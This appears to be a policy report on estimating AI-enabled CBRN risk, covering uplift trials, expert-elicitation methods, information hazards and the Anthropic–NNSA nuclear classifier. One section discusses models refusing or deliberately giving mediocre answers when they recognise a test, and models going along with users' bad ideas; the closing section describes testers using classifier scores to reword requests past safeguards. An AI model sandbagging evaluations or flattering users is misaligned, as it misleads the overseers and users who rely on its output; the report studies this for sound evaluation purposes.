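Before the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial lost much of its power to detect a difference, leaving about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out uplift from AI.

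A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% interval for AI's effect on the main outcome from about ten percentage points worse to seven points better. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners, in eight weeks, the ten-point increase that Righetti assumes. It is weaker evidence about science graduates with more time.

The result can be entered into his model as an illustration. The team's combined estimate for the core sequence is a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying this interval to the graduates' success at production, with every other input unchanged, gives a yearly chance of an epidemic between 0.15% and 0.20%, compared with 0.16% without AI. Even 0.20% is a small increase, because trained biologists account for most of the risk in that model and the trial did not measure AI's effect on them.

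The trial did not test all of production. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. Difficulty obtaining materials and equipment might stop many people who could do the bench work with AI's help. But a determined attacker might work longer hours, practise at home and learn to use the models better than the volunteers did. Four in ten of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine, an obvious way to get help when something looks wrong. Yet people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would not necessarily have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

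Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most advanced models, partly because better models and tools have appeared since. The trial still seems to have been useful to people making estimates. Parry and colleagues report that forecasts of outbreak risk converged after the forecasters saw the result and each other's answers, although seeing each other's answers would narrow the range by itself.

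*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based trial, shows how much the result depends on the outcome measured. It tested 57 biology novices on existing benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Their accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI, according to the comparison of trials in the Amazon study. The laboratory participants used several of the same AI models, so better AI does not explain the difference between 4.16 and 1.4. Copying out the model's answer can raise a novice's benchmark score, in which case the score mostly measures the model, but it cannot produce a living cell culture.

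### Anthropic's trials with specialists

Public trials with 2026 models have tested only planning. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using those models. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up through practice.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if participants using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

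| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six biologists who had only the internet, so the model would cross a threshold based on whether AI helps. It fell well short of Anthropic's threshold, since nobody wrote a complete protocol and all but two people made at least four critical errors. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's threshold measures how close the result is to a working protocol, without comparing it to the control group. If the control group had averaged 1.5 critical errors, a model that gave no help at all could have crossed the same threshold.

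Anthropic also points out that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap, because the work is hard even for experts. In a risk model, these figures apply to planning, or to the part of production that depends on good instructions, but they can't give the probability of production as a whole.

These trials have so few participants that their results can mislead in either direction. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which may be due to chance or to the extra day over which the Opus 4.5 groups could spread their work. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and Anthropic would have considered even one credible plan notable if the model had contributed a lot to it. Graders found none. But if one in four such biologists could produce such a plan, a ten-person trial would still find none about 6% of the time. If one in ten could, which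 would be a frightening success rate, the trial would find none about a third of the time.

By September, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, its published human evidence consisted mainly of expert red-teaming and an exercise with small teams. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. In the red-teaming, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two of the three chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. A fourth expert who also gave it a 0 would have lowered the median from 3 to 1.5, below the median of 2 that Anthropic had treated in April as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. On this evidence, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is right to object that the verdict may rest on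 fewer than ten experts in all.

The team exercise comes closest to testing Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches if it can stand in for scarce experts. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models and worked on a defensive task. In the June version, with Claude Mythos 5, teams with generalist biologists outperformed teams with specialists in the relevant field. The graders thought two days of a team's output represented 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic listed this among its strongest evidence that the model might have reached CB-2. In September, two specialist teams slightly outscored three generalist teams, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

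The change in order means very little with so few teams. The more useful finding is that graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. This suggests the model can replace some expertise, but every team in September had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much specialists' and generalists' work would have differed without it. Adding a few teams without AI would show this. Seven of nine participants called the task impossible without the model.

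### When the model holds back

All of these results assume that the model performed as well as it could. Evaluators usually test a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Refusals also lowered the final model's scores on several evaluations, so Anthropic used results from an earlier, more compliant version. It believes the remaining refusals and underperformance do not significantly affect its conclusions.

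A deliberately mediocre answer is harder to detect than a refusal. A model that recognised a trial as a test, or objected to the task, could give plausible but flawed advice, and participants who lacked the knowledge to spot the flaw would include it in their plans. The trial would then measure less uplift than an attacker could get by disguising the purpose of the work. Trials that use mock attack plans are especially vulnerable to this because the requests reveal their purpose. The volunteers in Hong's trial asked about ordinary laboratory work, which gave the models much less reason to underperform.

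Evaluators can check whether a trial understates how much a model can help with a dangerous task by also giving people harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the model helps much more with the harmless tasks, the result on the dangerous task is probably too low. The comparison won't be perfect, because the tasks won't be exactly equally hard, but it costs little compared with the trial itself.

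Ordinary incompetence can look similar. Anthropic's experts found that its models present overoptimistic plans and extend a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. A user who knows how to object gets a better answer. Anthropic also can't test whether the biological designs its models produce would work, so a grader who thinks a design has failed may sometimes be wrong.

### Whose baseline, and which people

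Keeping a trial's comparison group from using AI is becoming harder. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search results as well as chatbots, and four of the 76 people in its internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding those four from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

Companies also differ on whether the baseline should include existing AI. Amazon gave its control group only a search engine, whereas Meta's framework, according to the Amazon study, counts existing AI among the baseline tools. If Amazon's control group had used a freely available chatbot, which would have been the proper test under Meta's wording, the radiological uplift might have disappeared. Adding a third group with last year's best public model would let a company report the uplift over each baseline from one trial. Regulators should probably insist on this third group, because a company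 that picks its baseline after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes its model look safe.

The choice of participants is also open to dispute. Several of Anthropic's experts thought Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, although one suspected that people fail to notice errors outside their own field. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners in a laboratory get less from AI than experts do, because they can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete. Both could be true if AI closes the gap between novices and experts in written work but not in laboratory work. The protocols Mythos Preview wrote alone were about as good as those it wrote with biologists, so the user's own training may soon matter little for written work. A novice and an expert might then submit equally good plans, and a trial that assessed only the plans would show a large uplift for the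 novice, even though the novice's chance of carrying out the plan might hardly have changed.

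## How expert workshops are designed and what they produce

No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack, so anyone who quantifies a CBRN risk has to ask specialists. One way is to hold a workshop, as the Commission plans to do under its CBRN contract. The organisers decide whom to invite, what to ask and how to combine the answers, and these choices can change the result severalfold.

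Two workshops on AI risk have useful public records. One, held in Paris in February 2025, was about AI and biology, and the other was about how to build AI risk models. Both mainly produced recommendations. Getting estimates from a group requires a stricter procedure, which researchers developed in other fields and have started to use for AI.

### The Paris meeting on AI and biology

RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held the Paris workshop on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as policymakers, technical experts and others from public and private organisations in advanced industrial economies. A shorter RAND account with the same title gives their number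 as about 25. The three sessions covered risk thresholds and safeguards, research priorities, and how the different groups could work together.

The organisers also gave participants questionnaires beforehand. This is an easy way to find out what people think before they have heard each other, and it shows where they disagree, so the sessions can concentrate on those disagreements. Organisers who repeat the questions afterwards can also see whose minds the discussion changed.

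Participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They strongly supported "if-then" thresholds like those in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which pair a concrete trigger with a response agreed in advance. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that these thresholds appealed to participants partly because they allow timely action even when nobody can fully quantify the risk.

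If-then thresholds also suit a group whose members disagree about the risk. One expert may put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1% and another at 3%, yet both may agree that a model needs safeguards if it enables half of all beginners to complete production. But the disagreement returns when someone has to choose the exact trigger. A trigger of 10% of beginners is far stricter than one of 50%, and nobody can say which is right without some estimate of risk. The group was right to want measurable indicators, but choosing them still requires a scenario and at least a rough risk model.

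The participants also proposed eight actions, including international standards, "coalitions of the willing", and investment in risk measurement and safe testing environments. These are sensible but so general that people with very different views of the risk could support them all.

A workshop's results depend on the task participants are given. In January 2026, RAND and Helena held a two-day workshop in Washington with 22 participants. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers divided them into small teams and gave each team part of the chain from AI capability to harm. The teams proposed specific safeguards, identified how each might fail, and drafted preliminary plans for who would do what. Because each team works on only one part of the chain, it may not notice that its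 safeguard pushes attackers towards another part.

### The workshop on AI risk models

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop they had held on risk modelling itself. The 22 participants were experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, and they discussed five subjects.

| Subject | Main questions | Where the discussion ended |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | What kind of diagram suits which risk? How many dependencies should it include? | No agreement on the diagram, but a growing view that the field needs several risk models |
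| Scope | How many scenarios should a risk model cover, and in how much detail? | Doubts that more detail is worthwhile when data are so poor |
| Evidence | How should modellers combine tests, incident records and expert judgement? | Broad agreement that tests should fit particular scenarios |
| Validation | How can anyone check a risk model, and when should its makers update it? | General agreement that new evidence should trigger updates, but none on how often to expect them |
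| Governance | Who should build, check and see risk models? | Support for separating helpers from auditors, and for showing different readers different amounts of detail |

Several risk models are worth building because their results can agree in useful ways even when their numbers differ. Suppose one model of a scenario gives 10 expected deaths a year and another gives 200, but in both, screening customers reduces the risk more than an extra content filter would. A government can act on that ranking without knowing which total is right, but it can't use the ranking to decide whether the AI model is safe to release, because that depends on the total.

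Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters average several models and give more weight to those that have been more accurate in the past. CBRN risk models have no track record to base such weights on, and two of them may agree only because the same few specialists supplied the numbers for both.

To keep risk models up to date, participants suggested recording each assumption alongside its evidence and the modellers' confidence in it. An entry might state that beginners rarely complete production even with AI, cite the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models as evidence, and rate the confidence as low for newer models. After a new trial, a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, the modellers could then see which entries to revise. This is probably the workshop's most practical idea, because it takes little effort and lets a new team take over the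 risk model from the people who built it.

Some participants thought AI developers should have to produce at least the basic risk models, which outside evaluators would then challenge or extend using their own information. Developers know their AI models best, and this arrangement would put the cost on them. But a reviewer who starts from a company's estimate of 0.1% will find it hard to arrive at 5%, so outside evaluators should write down their own estimates before they read the company's.

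The workshop also produced an independence rule that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude some of the Commission's own CBRN contractors, because they have tested models for OpenAI. The paper's research priorities include assigning evaluators to companies at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

Participants discussed having the whole field overseen by a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises the results of many independent models. But they noted that because the panel works by consensus, governments that prefer low estimates can put pressure on it, and that AI companies would have a similar motive.

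The main gap is in the participants' expertise. Jackson and colleagues say their paper covers CBRN, but the fields they list for participants don't include biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons. The group was well placed to discuss how to structure and audit a risk model, but its conclusions about what CBRN specialists can estimate or safely disclose need checking with those specialists.

### Turning separate judgements into a group estimate

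When people estimate a number together in a meeting, the first or most senior speaker tends to influence everyone else. Structured elicitation reduces this influence by having participants answer privately. There is no single accepted procedure, and *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five for use in healthcare, including Delphi and IDEA, the two that AI researchers have mostly adopted.

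In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. Classic Delphi minimises direct contact between the experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this approach with 272 experts, who rated AI risks in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October after seeing how others had answered and why.

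The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that it grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Researchers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

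Suppose a panel has to estimate how many of 100 science graduates could complete production within three months with help from a particular AI model. The organisers begin with a briefing to explain the procedure and make sure everyone interprets the question the same way, including whether the graduates already have a laboratory. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the wording beforehand. Before the discussion, panel members may consult anyone except each other, although a CBRN panel would need tighter rules about whom they can ask.

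Each expert then privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible answer, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The order matters, because people who start with a best guess tend to choose extremes too close to it. One expert might answer 2, 10, 5 and 60%. Since another might be 90% confident in their range, the analyst adjusts all the ranges to a common level, often 80%:

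**Lower end = 5 − (5 − 2) × 80/60 = 1**

**Upper end = 5 + (10 − 5) × 80/60 ≈ 11.7**

The analyst sends everyone a chart of the estimates, labelled with code names, and the panel meets to discuss them. The facilitator might ask what would make the true answer very high or very low. The aim is to share evidence and find misunderstandings, so nobody has to agree. If one expert said 30 because she assumed that the graduates could keep trying for a year, the discussion should reveal that assumption. Everyone then privately makes a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates.

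Hemming and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a panel that estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the one who gave the high answer, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

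AI researchers have adapted the procedure. Murray and colleagues give experts the whole risk model and all the background information before the first round, whereas Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background information until the discussion so that experts don't anchor on it. Experts do need to know what an unfamiliar AI model can do before they estimate how much it would help, so a reasonable compromise would be to give them the test results at the start and other people's risk estimates later.

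The workload for experts is another problem. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one risk model required 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate included a low, a high, a best guess and a confidence level, so every expert gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The cyber team let experts work in their own time and used superforecasters to run the online discussion, but tired experts may still give careless answers.

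### How the choice of average changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 12% and the median is 5%. A third way to combine the estimates is the geometric mean of odds. Dividing the chance that the attack happens by the chance that it doesn't gives odds of 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.061, a probability of about 6%.

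None of these is the correct average for every purpose, and each reacts differently when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 1% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate, but it is the right figure for calculating expected harm if the organisers think each expert is equally likely to be right. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people, it gives 120 expected deaths a year, compared with 50 for the median. The median limits the effect of one careless or dishonest answer, but it does the same to an answer from the one expert who noticed something the others missed. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer, but one expert who is almost certain that nothing will happen can greatly reduce it.

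If the regulator's limit were 10%, the AI model in the first row would exceed it under the mean but not under the other two methods. Anyone who chose the method after seeing the estimates could therefore determine the decision. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a proposal for running Delphi panels made up of AI models, notes that the right summary depends on how people will use the result. The organisers should settle that use, and the method, before the first round. They should also publish the result under the other methods, which takes little extra work.

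Organisers can also give some experts more weight. If the expert who said 30% counted for half and the others for a quarter each, the mean would rise to 16.5%. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and publications are poor guides to who will estimate well, and that the best guide is past performance on similar questions. Few such questions exist for CBRN, but forecasts of uplift trials would be a start. Virologists' predictions for the trial of novices in a laboratory were further from the result than any other group's, so weighting a panel by accuracy on that trial would give them less influence. One trial is a weak basis for this, since the same virologists might be the best judges of a trial whose participants are experts.

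### What regulators, companies and independent experts should do

A panel can be small. Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 people and cite evidence that groups improve little beyond 6 to 12. Variety matters more than size, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. A CBRN panel needs people who understand laboratory work, people who know how attackers operate, and people who know what AI models can do. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists with deep knowledge of a field and enough knowledge of AI are very scarce.

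AI companies know the most about their own models but have a motive to produce a low estimate of the risk. Their presence may also make other participants cautious, especially anyone who hopes to work for them. Excluding them would leave the panel guessing about the model, so company staff should probably present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the experts discuss their estimates. If staff submit estimates, the organisers can report the result with and without those estimates.

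The regulator's role is closest to what the IDEA guide calls the "problem owner", the person who needs the answer. The AI Office should explain the decision it faces and check that the questions will help it decide. It should avoid hinting at the answer it expects, particularly when its own contractors are on the panel.

Hemming and colleagues limit structured elicitation to questions of fact and exclude value judgements, so deciding how much risk to accept is also the regulator's job. If a workshop proposes a threshold, its report should separate the estimate from the decision about what is acceptable.

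Independent experts should supply most of the estimates, and organisers should publish any ties they have to companies or government. A wider group makes the result easier for outsiders to accept, although participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected it to make agreement harder and create more opportunities for lobbying. NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group on biological tests with experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its tasks include clarifying how the tests relate to the threat models they are meant to represent. A group like this can agree on how to report a test even if its members could never share intelligence about attackers.

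### Who frames the scenarios

Whoever writes a workshop's background papers strongly influences what it discusses. Before the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in June 2025, more than 50 experts received three papers. The roundtable's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, credits the first, on how to frame the risks, to a staff member of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and also funded the event. The paper may well have been fair, but everyone started from one account of the problem. If such a paper presents lone beginners as the main danger, fewer people are likely to bring up state programmes or chemical weapons.

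Jackson and colleagues had a similar problem, because their paper compares two methods of risk modelling and they had helped to develop both. This made them well informed, but a critic who thought neither method worth using would have had to argue against the structure of the discussion as well as its content.

The simplest remedy is to ask participants which scenarios worry them before sending them anything to read, perhaps in a questionnaire like the one in Paris. The organisers can then add any scenarios they had missed. They could also test their background papers on simulated panels like those in *Scalable Delphi*, which can repeat the exercise with only one thing changed. If changing the introduction doubled the panel's estimates, the organisers would have a reason to rewrite it, although human experts might not react the same way.

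### Information hazards and tiered disclosure

A successful CBRN workshop can create an information hazard. The organisers bring together people who each know part of a problem and ask them where attackers fail and what would help attackers succeed, so the notes could be more dangerous than anything the participants had published separately.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that RAND developed for its own biosecurity research. Researchers rate the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales. A grid combines the two ratings to place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restrictions. Higher-risk work may continue with limits on publishing methods or data, and in rare cases the researchers stop it. An independent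 reviewer checks the assessment, which the researchers repeat during and after the project.

Workshop organisers could use the same procedure on the agenda, the notes and the final report. The ratings are expert guesses, and Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that an approach that relies heavily on self-regulation can fail. The independent reviewer is therefore important, especially if the organisers would benefit from an impressive publication.

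The usual response to an information hazard is tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. The public might see the method and the range of overall estimates, vetted reviewers might see the estimates for each stage, and a few officials might see the technical reasons behind those estimates. Experts at both the June 2025 roundtable and Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported some form of tiered disclosure.

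Participants in the risk-modelling workshop thought that a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its numbers, and less sensitive. For CBRN, the structure will sometimes be more sensitive. An overall estimate of 0.3% a year doesn't help an attacker, but a detailed diagram of the routes through a stage could show them one they hadn't considered. Organisers should review each item separately instead of assuming that structure is safe to publish.

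Organisers also have to decide whether to classify the meeting. Classification allows officials to discuss intelligence, but it excludes most company staff, academics and foreign experts, and outsiders can't check the result. An open meeting avoids these limits, but officials can't discuss intelligence there. Even a nuclear weapons laboratory can host a workshop and report on it publicly. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, published a summary of its March 2026 biosecurity workshop. The summary notes that almost no one works between the public and private sectors, and suggests that the national security laboratories could help connect the two.

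Companies may also withhold information for legal reasons. If a company describes a dangerous scenario before it has a safeguard ready, someone could later use that description against it in court. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested "safe harbour" rules to protect companies that disclose in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. But a safe harbour should cover only the disclosure. If it also excused a company for leaving the problem unfixed, the company could report a danger and keep selling the model.

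### How to record disagreement

Most AI workshop reports make it hard to tell how many participants held a view. Jackson and colleagues write of "broad agreement" and of what "some participants" argued, and they combine the discussion with their own later analysis. The Federation of American Scientists presents policy options with a note that participants do not necessarily endorse them. Reporting views this way lets participants speak freely without committing their employers.

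Delphi studies can define agreement precisely. For some of its ratings, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted a result as consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. This rule is demanding, but if all 272 experts answered, up to 27 of them could still have given ratings more than one point from the median.

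Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final estimate along with the group's. This matters most when one person disagrees sharply. If nine experts say 1% and one says 40%, the mean is 4.9%, a figure none of them believes. A reader who sees all ten estimates will want to know why one is so high. If the reason is too sensitive to publish, the organisers can still publish the estimate and let a cleared reviewer examine the reason.

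### Whether a panel only dresses up guesses as numbers

Critics object that when a dozen people with hardly any data produce a figure such as 1.3%, officials may treat it as a measurement, since the decimal point suggests a precision that nobody has. The same specialists also tend to sit on several panels, so a second panel that reaches a similar figure adds less support than it seems to. Hemming and colleagues accept that a good procedure doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, and that nobody can check most of them.

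The usual defence of expert estimates is that unstated guesses are worse. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, point out that people turn to expert elicitation when they have to make a critical decision and data are missing or uninformative. A company that releases an AI model has already judged that the risk is low enough, whether or not it wrote down a number. Writing one down exposes disagreements that a word like "unlikely" would hide, so people can look for the reasons.

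Stating a guess is better than hiding it, but doing so doesn't show how much weight the guess deserves. People can also give a published number more authority than they would give a manager's private hunch. Panels can reduce this danger by rounding heavily and giving a range. They can also include some questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the result of a trial in progress, so readers have some evidence of how well the panel estimates.

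The range of the experts' estimates matters most when a regulator uses it to make a decision. Suppose their estimates of the added yearly risk run from 0.1% to 3%. If a safeguard is worth its cost at any added risk above 0.05%, the regulator can require it without knowing which expert is right. If it is worth its cost only above 1%, the panel hasn't settled whether to require it, and averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement.

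## Nuclear risk and the knowledge only governments hold

A panel of experts can discuss only what the law allows. In biology and chemistry they can still discuss a lot, because universities and companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, but governments hold most of the detailed knowledge about nuclear weapons and keep it secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be classified from the moment someone produces it, even outside government, although the courts have never settled how far this applies to private work. An AI company that wrote its own nuclear test with an answer key might therefore create the information it wanted to keep from users, but without the key it couldn't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

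Anthropic's solution was to work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The 2024 Homeland Security report

The US government earlier relied on consultation. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people could misuse AI for CBRN weapons. The department had to consult the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, then recommend how to oversee the models that posed a risk. It sent its report to the president in April 2024 and published it in June. The department found, among other things, that known weaknesses in US biological and chemical security rules could become more dangerous as researchers used AI more.

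A consultation like this can cover all four kinds of weapon and show officials where specialists disagree. But a company that read the report would not learn whether its next model could help someone build a weapon. The work was also based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Testing in a top secret environment

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. In such an environment, testers can ask classified questions and compare the answers with classified facts.

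The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The results came too late to affect that release, but they could improve safeguards and inform later decisions.

Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. The NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency's evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Building a risk model requires knowing which step of an attack an AI model would make easier, and by how much, but Anthropic may learn only that the AI model has become more worrying.

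### From the agency's judgement to a tool

After a year of tests, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a safeguard. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA drew up a list of indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations.

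To check the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of similar ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic didn't have to give the government its users' conversations.

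The NNSA can correct Anthropic's threat model this way without explaining why a subject matters. If Anthropic treats a subject as harmless and the agency marks it as concerning, Anthropic can change the classifier. This helps because the company would otherwise have had to guess which subjects were concerning.

But a correction is hard to apply to new cases without the reason behind it. Someone who has only the list, and doesn't know why a step is difficult, must wait for the next version to learn about a new kind of help with that step. The list also can't include anything that would give away a secret, just as a drinks company can tell an outside security firm to look for leaked messages about ingredients but can't name the secret one. The classifier could therefore miss a conversation that only a classified detail would reveal as dangerous, and only the government can judge how often that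 might happen.

### What the test results show

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. In preliminary testing, it detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

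These percentages fit a test of about 316 prompts, in which the classifier missed 12 of 231 concerning prompts and flagged none of the 85 harmless ones. With so few harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose 100,000 conversations are harmless and ten are concerning. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 1,000 false alarms while catching nine or ten real cases, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong. Anthropic's test could not show this problem, because nearly three-quarters of its prompts were concerning.

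Anthropic took the lack of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but it reports in the same post that the classifier did flag some conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. This arrangement is sensible if a flag only leads to a review, but if a flag blocked the user, each false alarm would interrupt a student or journalist before the review could correct it.

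The detection rate has limits too. Anthropic describes the invented prompts as clear examples and admits that real conversations are often ambiguous. An attacker would also try to disguise the purpose of a request. In a more realistic check, the classifier caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. But those prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the staff tried.

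At launch, the classifier monitored only part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic did not say how much. If it monitored a tenth, it would catch about 9.5% of concerning conversations with Claude at a 94.8% detection rate. It could not cover other companies' models, so an attacker could switch to another chatbot. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. No such classifier can monitor a model that people download and run themselves.

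### Whether there is anything to guard

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects much. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* reports that she considers Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

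She is right that the test results don't show there was a danger to begin with. A classifier attached to a model with no knowledge of physics could score just as well. But a model might help without any secret information, for example by explaining published science or finding mistakes in a plan. Someone who tries to get weapons advice may also deserve attention even if the advice is useless.

The NNSA's tests could largely settle how much Claude can help with nuclear misuse, but the results are secret. The agency's decision to help build a classifier is weak evidence that the testers found something worth monitoring, because a precaution that takes little effort could make sense even if they had found nothing.

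The same secrecy makes it hard to judge Anthropic's decision to drop its nuclear threshold in February 2026. None of the four priority risks in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns nuclear weapons. When choosing its priorities, Anthropic considers expected damage, whether AI has a clear role in creating the risk, historical precedent, and how hard it would be to get early warning.

Nuclear weapons would rank very high on damage but may rank low on the role of AI, since advice from a chatbot doesn't supply the nuclear material. This is probably a good enough reason to put biology first. But the NNSA has the best evidence on how much AI could help, and outsiders can't tell whether that evidence supported dropping the threshold. Anthropic could ask the agency to approve one public sentence saying whether the evidence supported that decision.

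### What the US and UK testing institutes do

Two other government bodies work with companies to test AI models for a wider range of risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's science and technology department. CAISI's work on CBRN includes red-teaming Opus 4.6 for Anthropic's upper biological threshold.

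Both institutes look for ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores and was in daily contact with them during critical phases. With the scores, a tester can see that rewording a request helped, for example by lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.6, even if the classifier still blocks it. An ordinary attacker would see only another refusal. Safeguards that survive such a test should therefore do at least as well against an outsider with similar skill and time.

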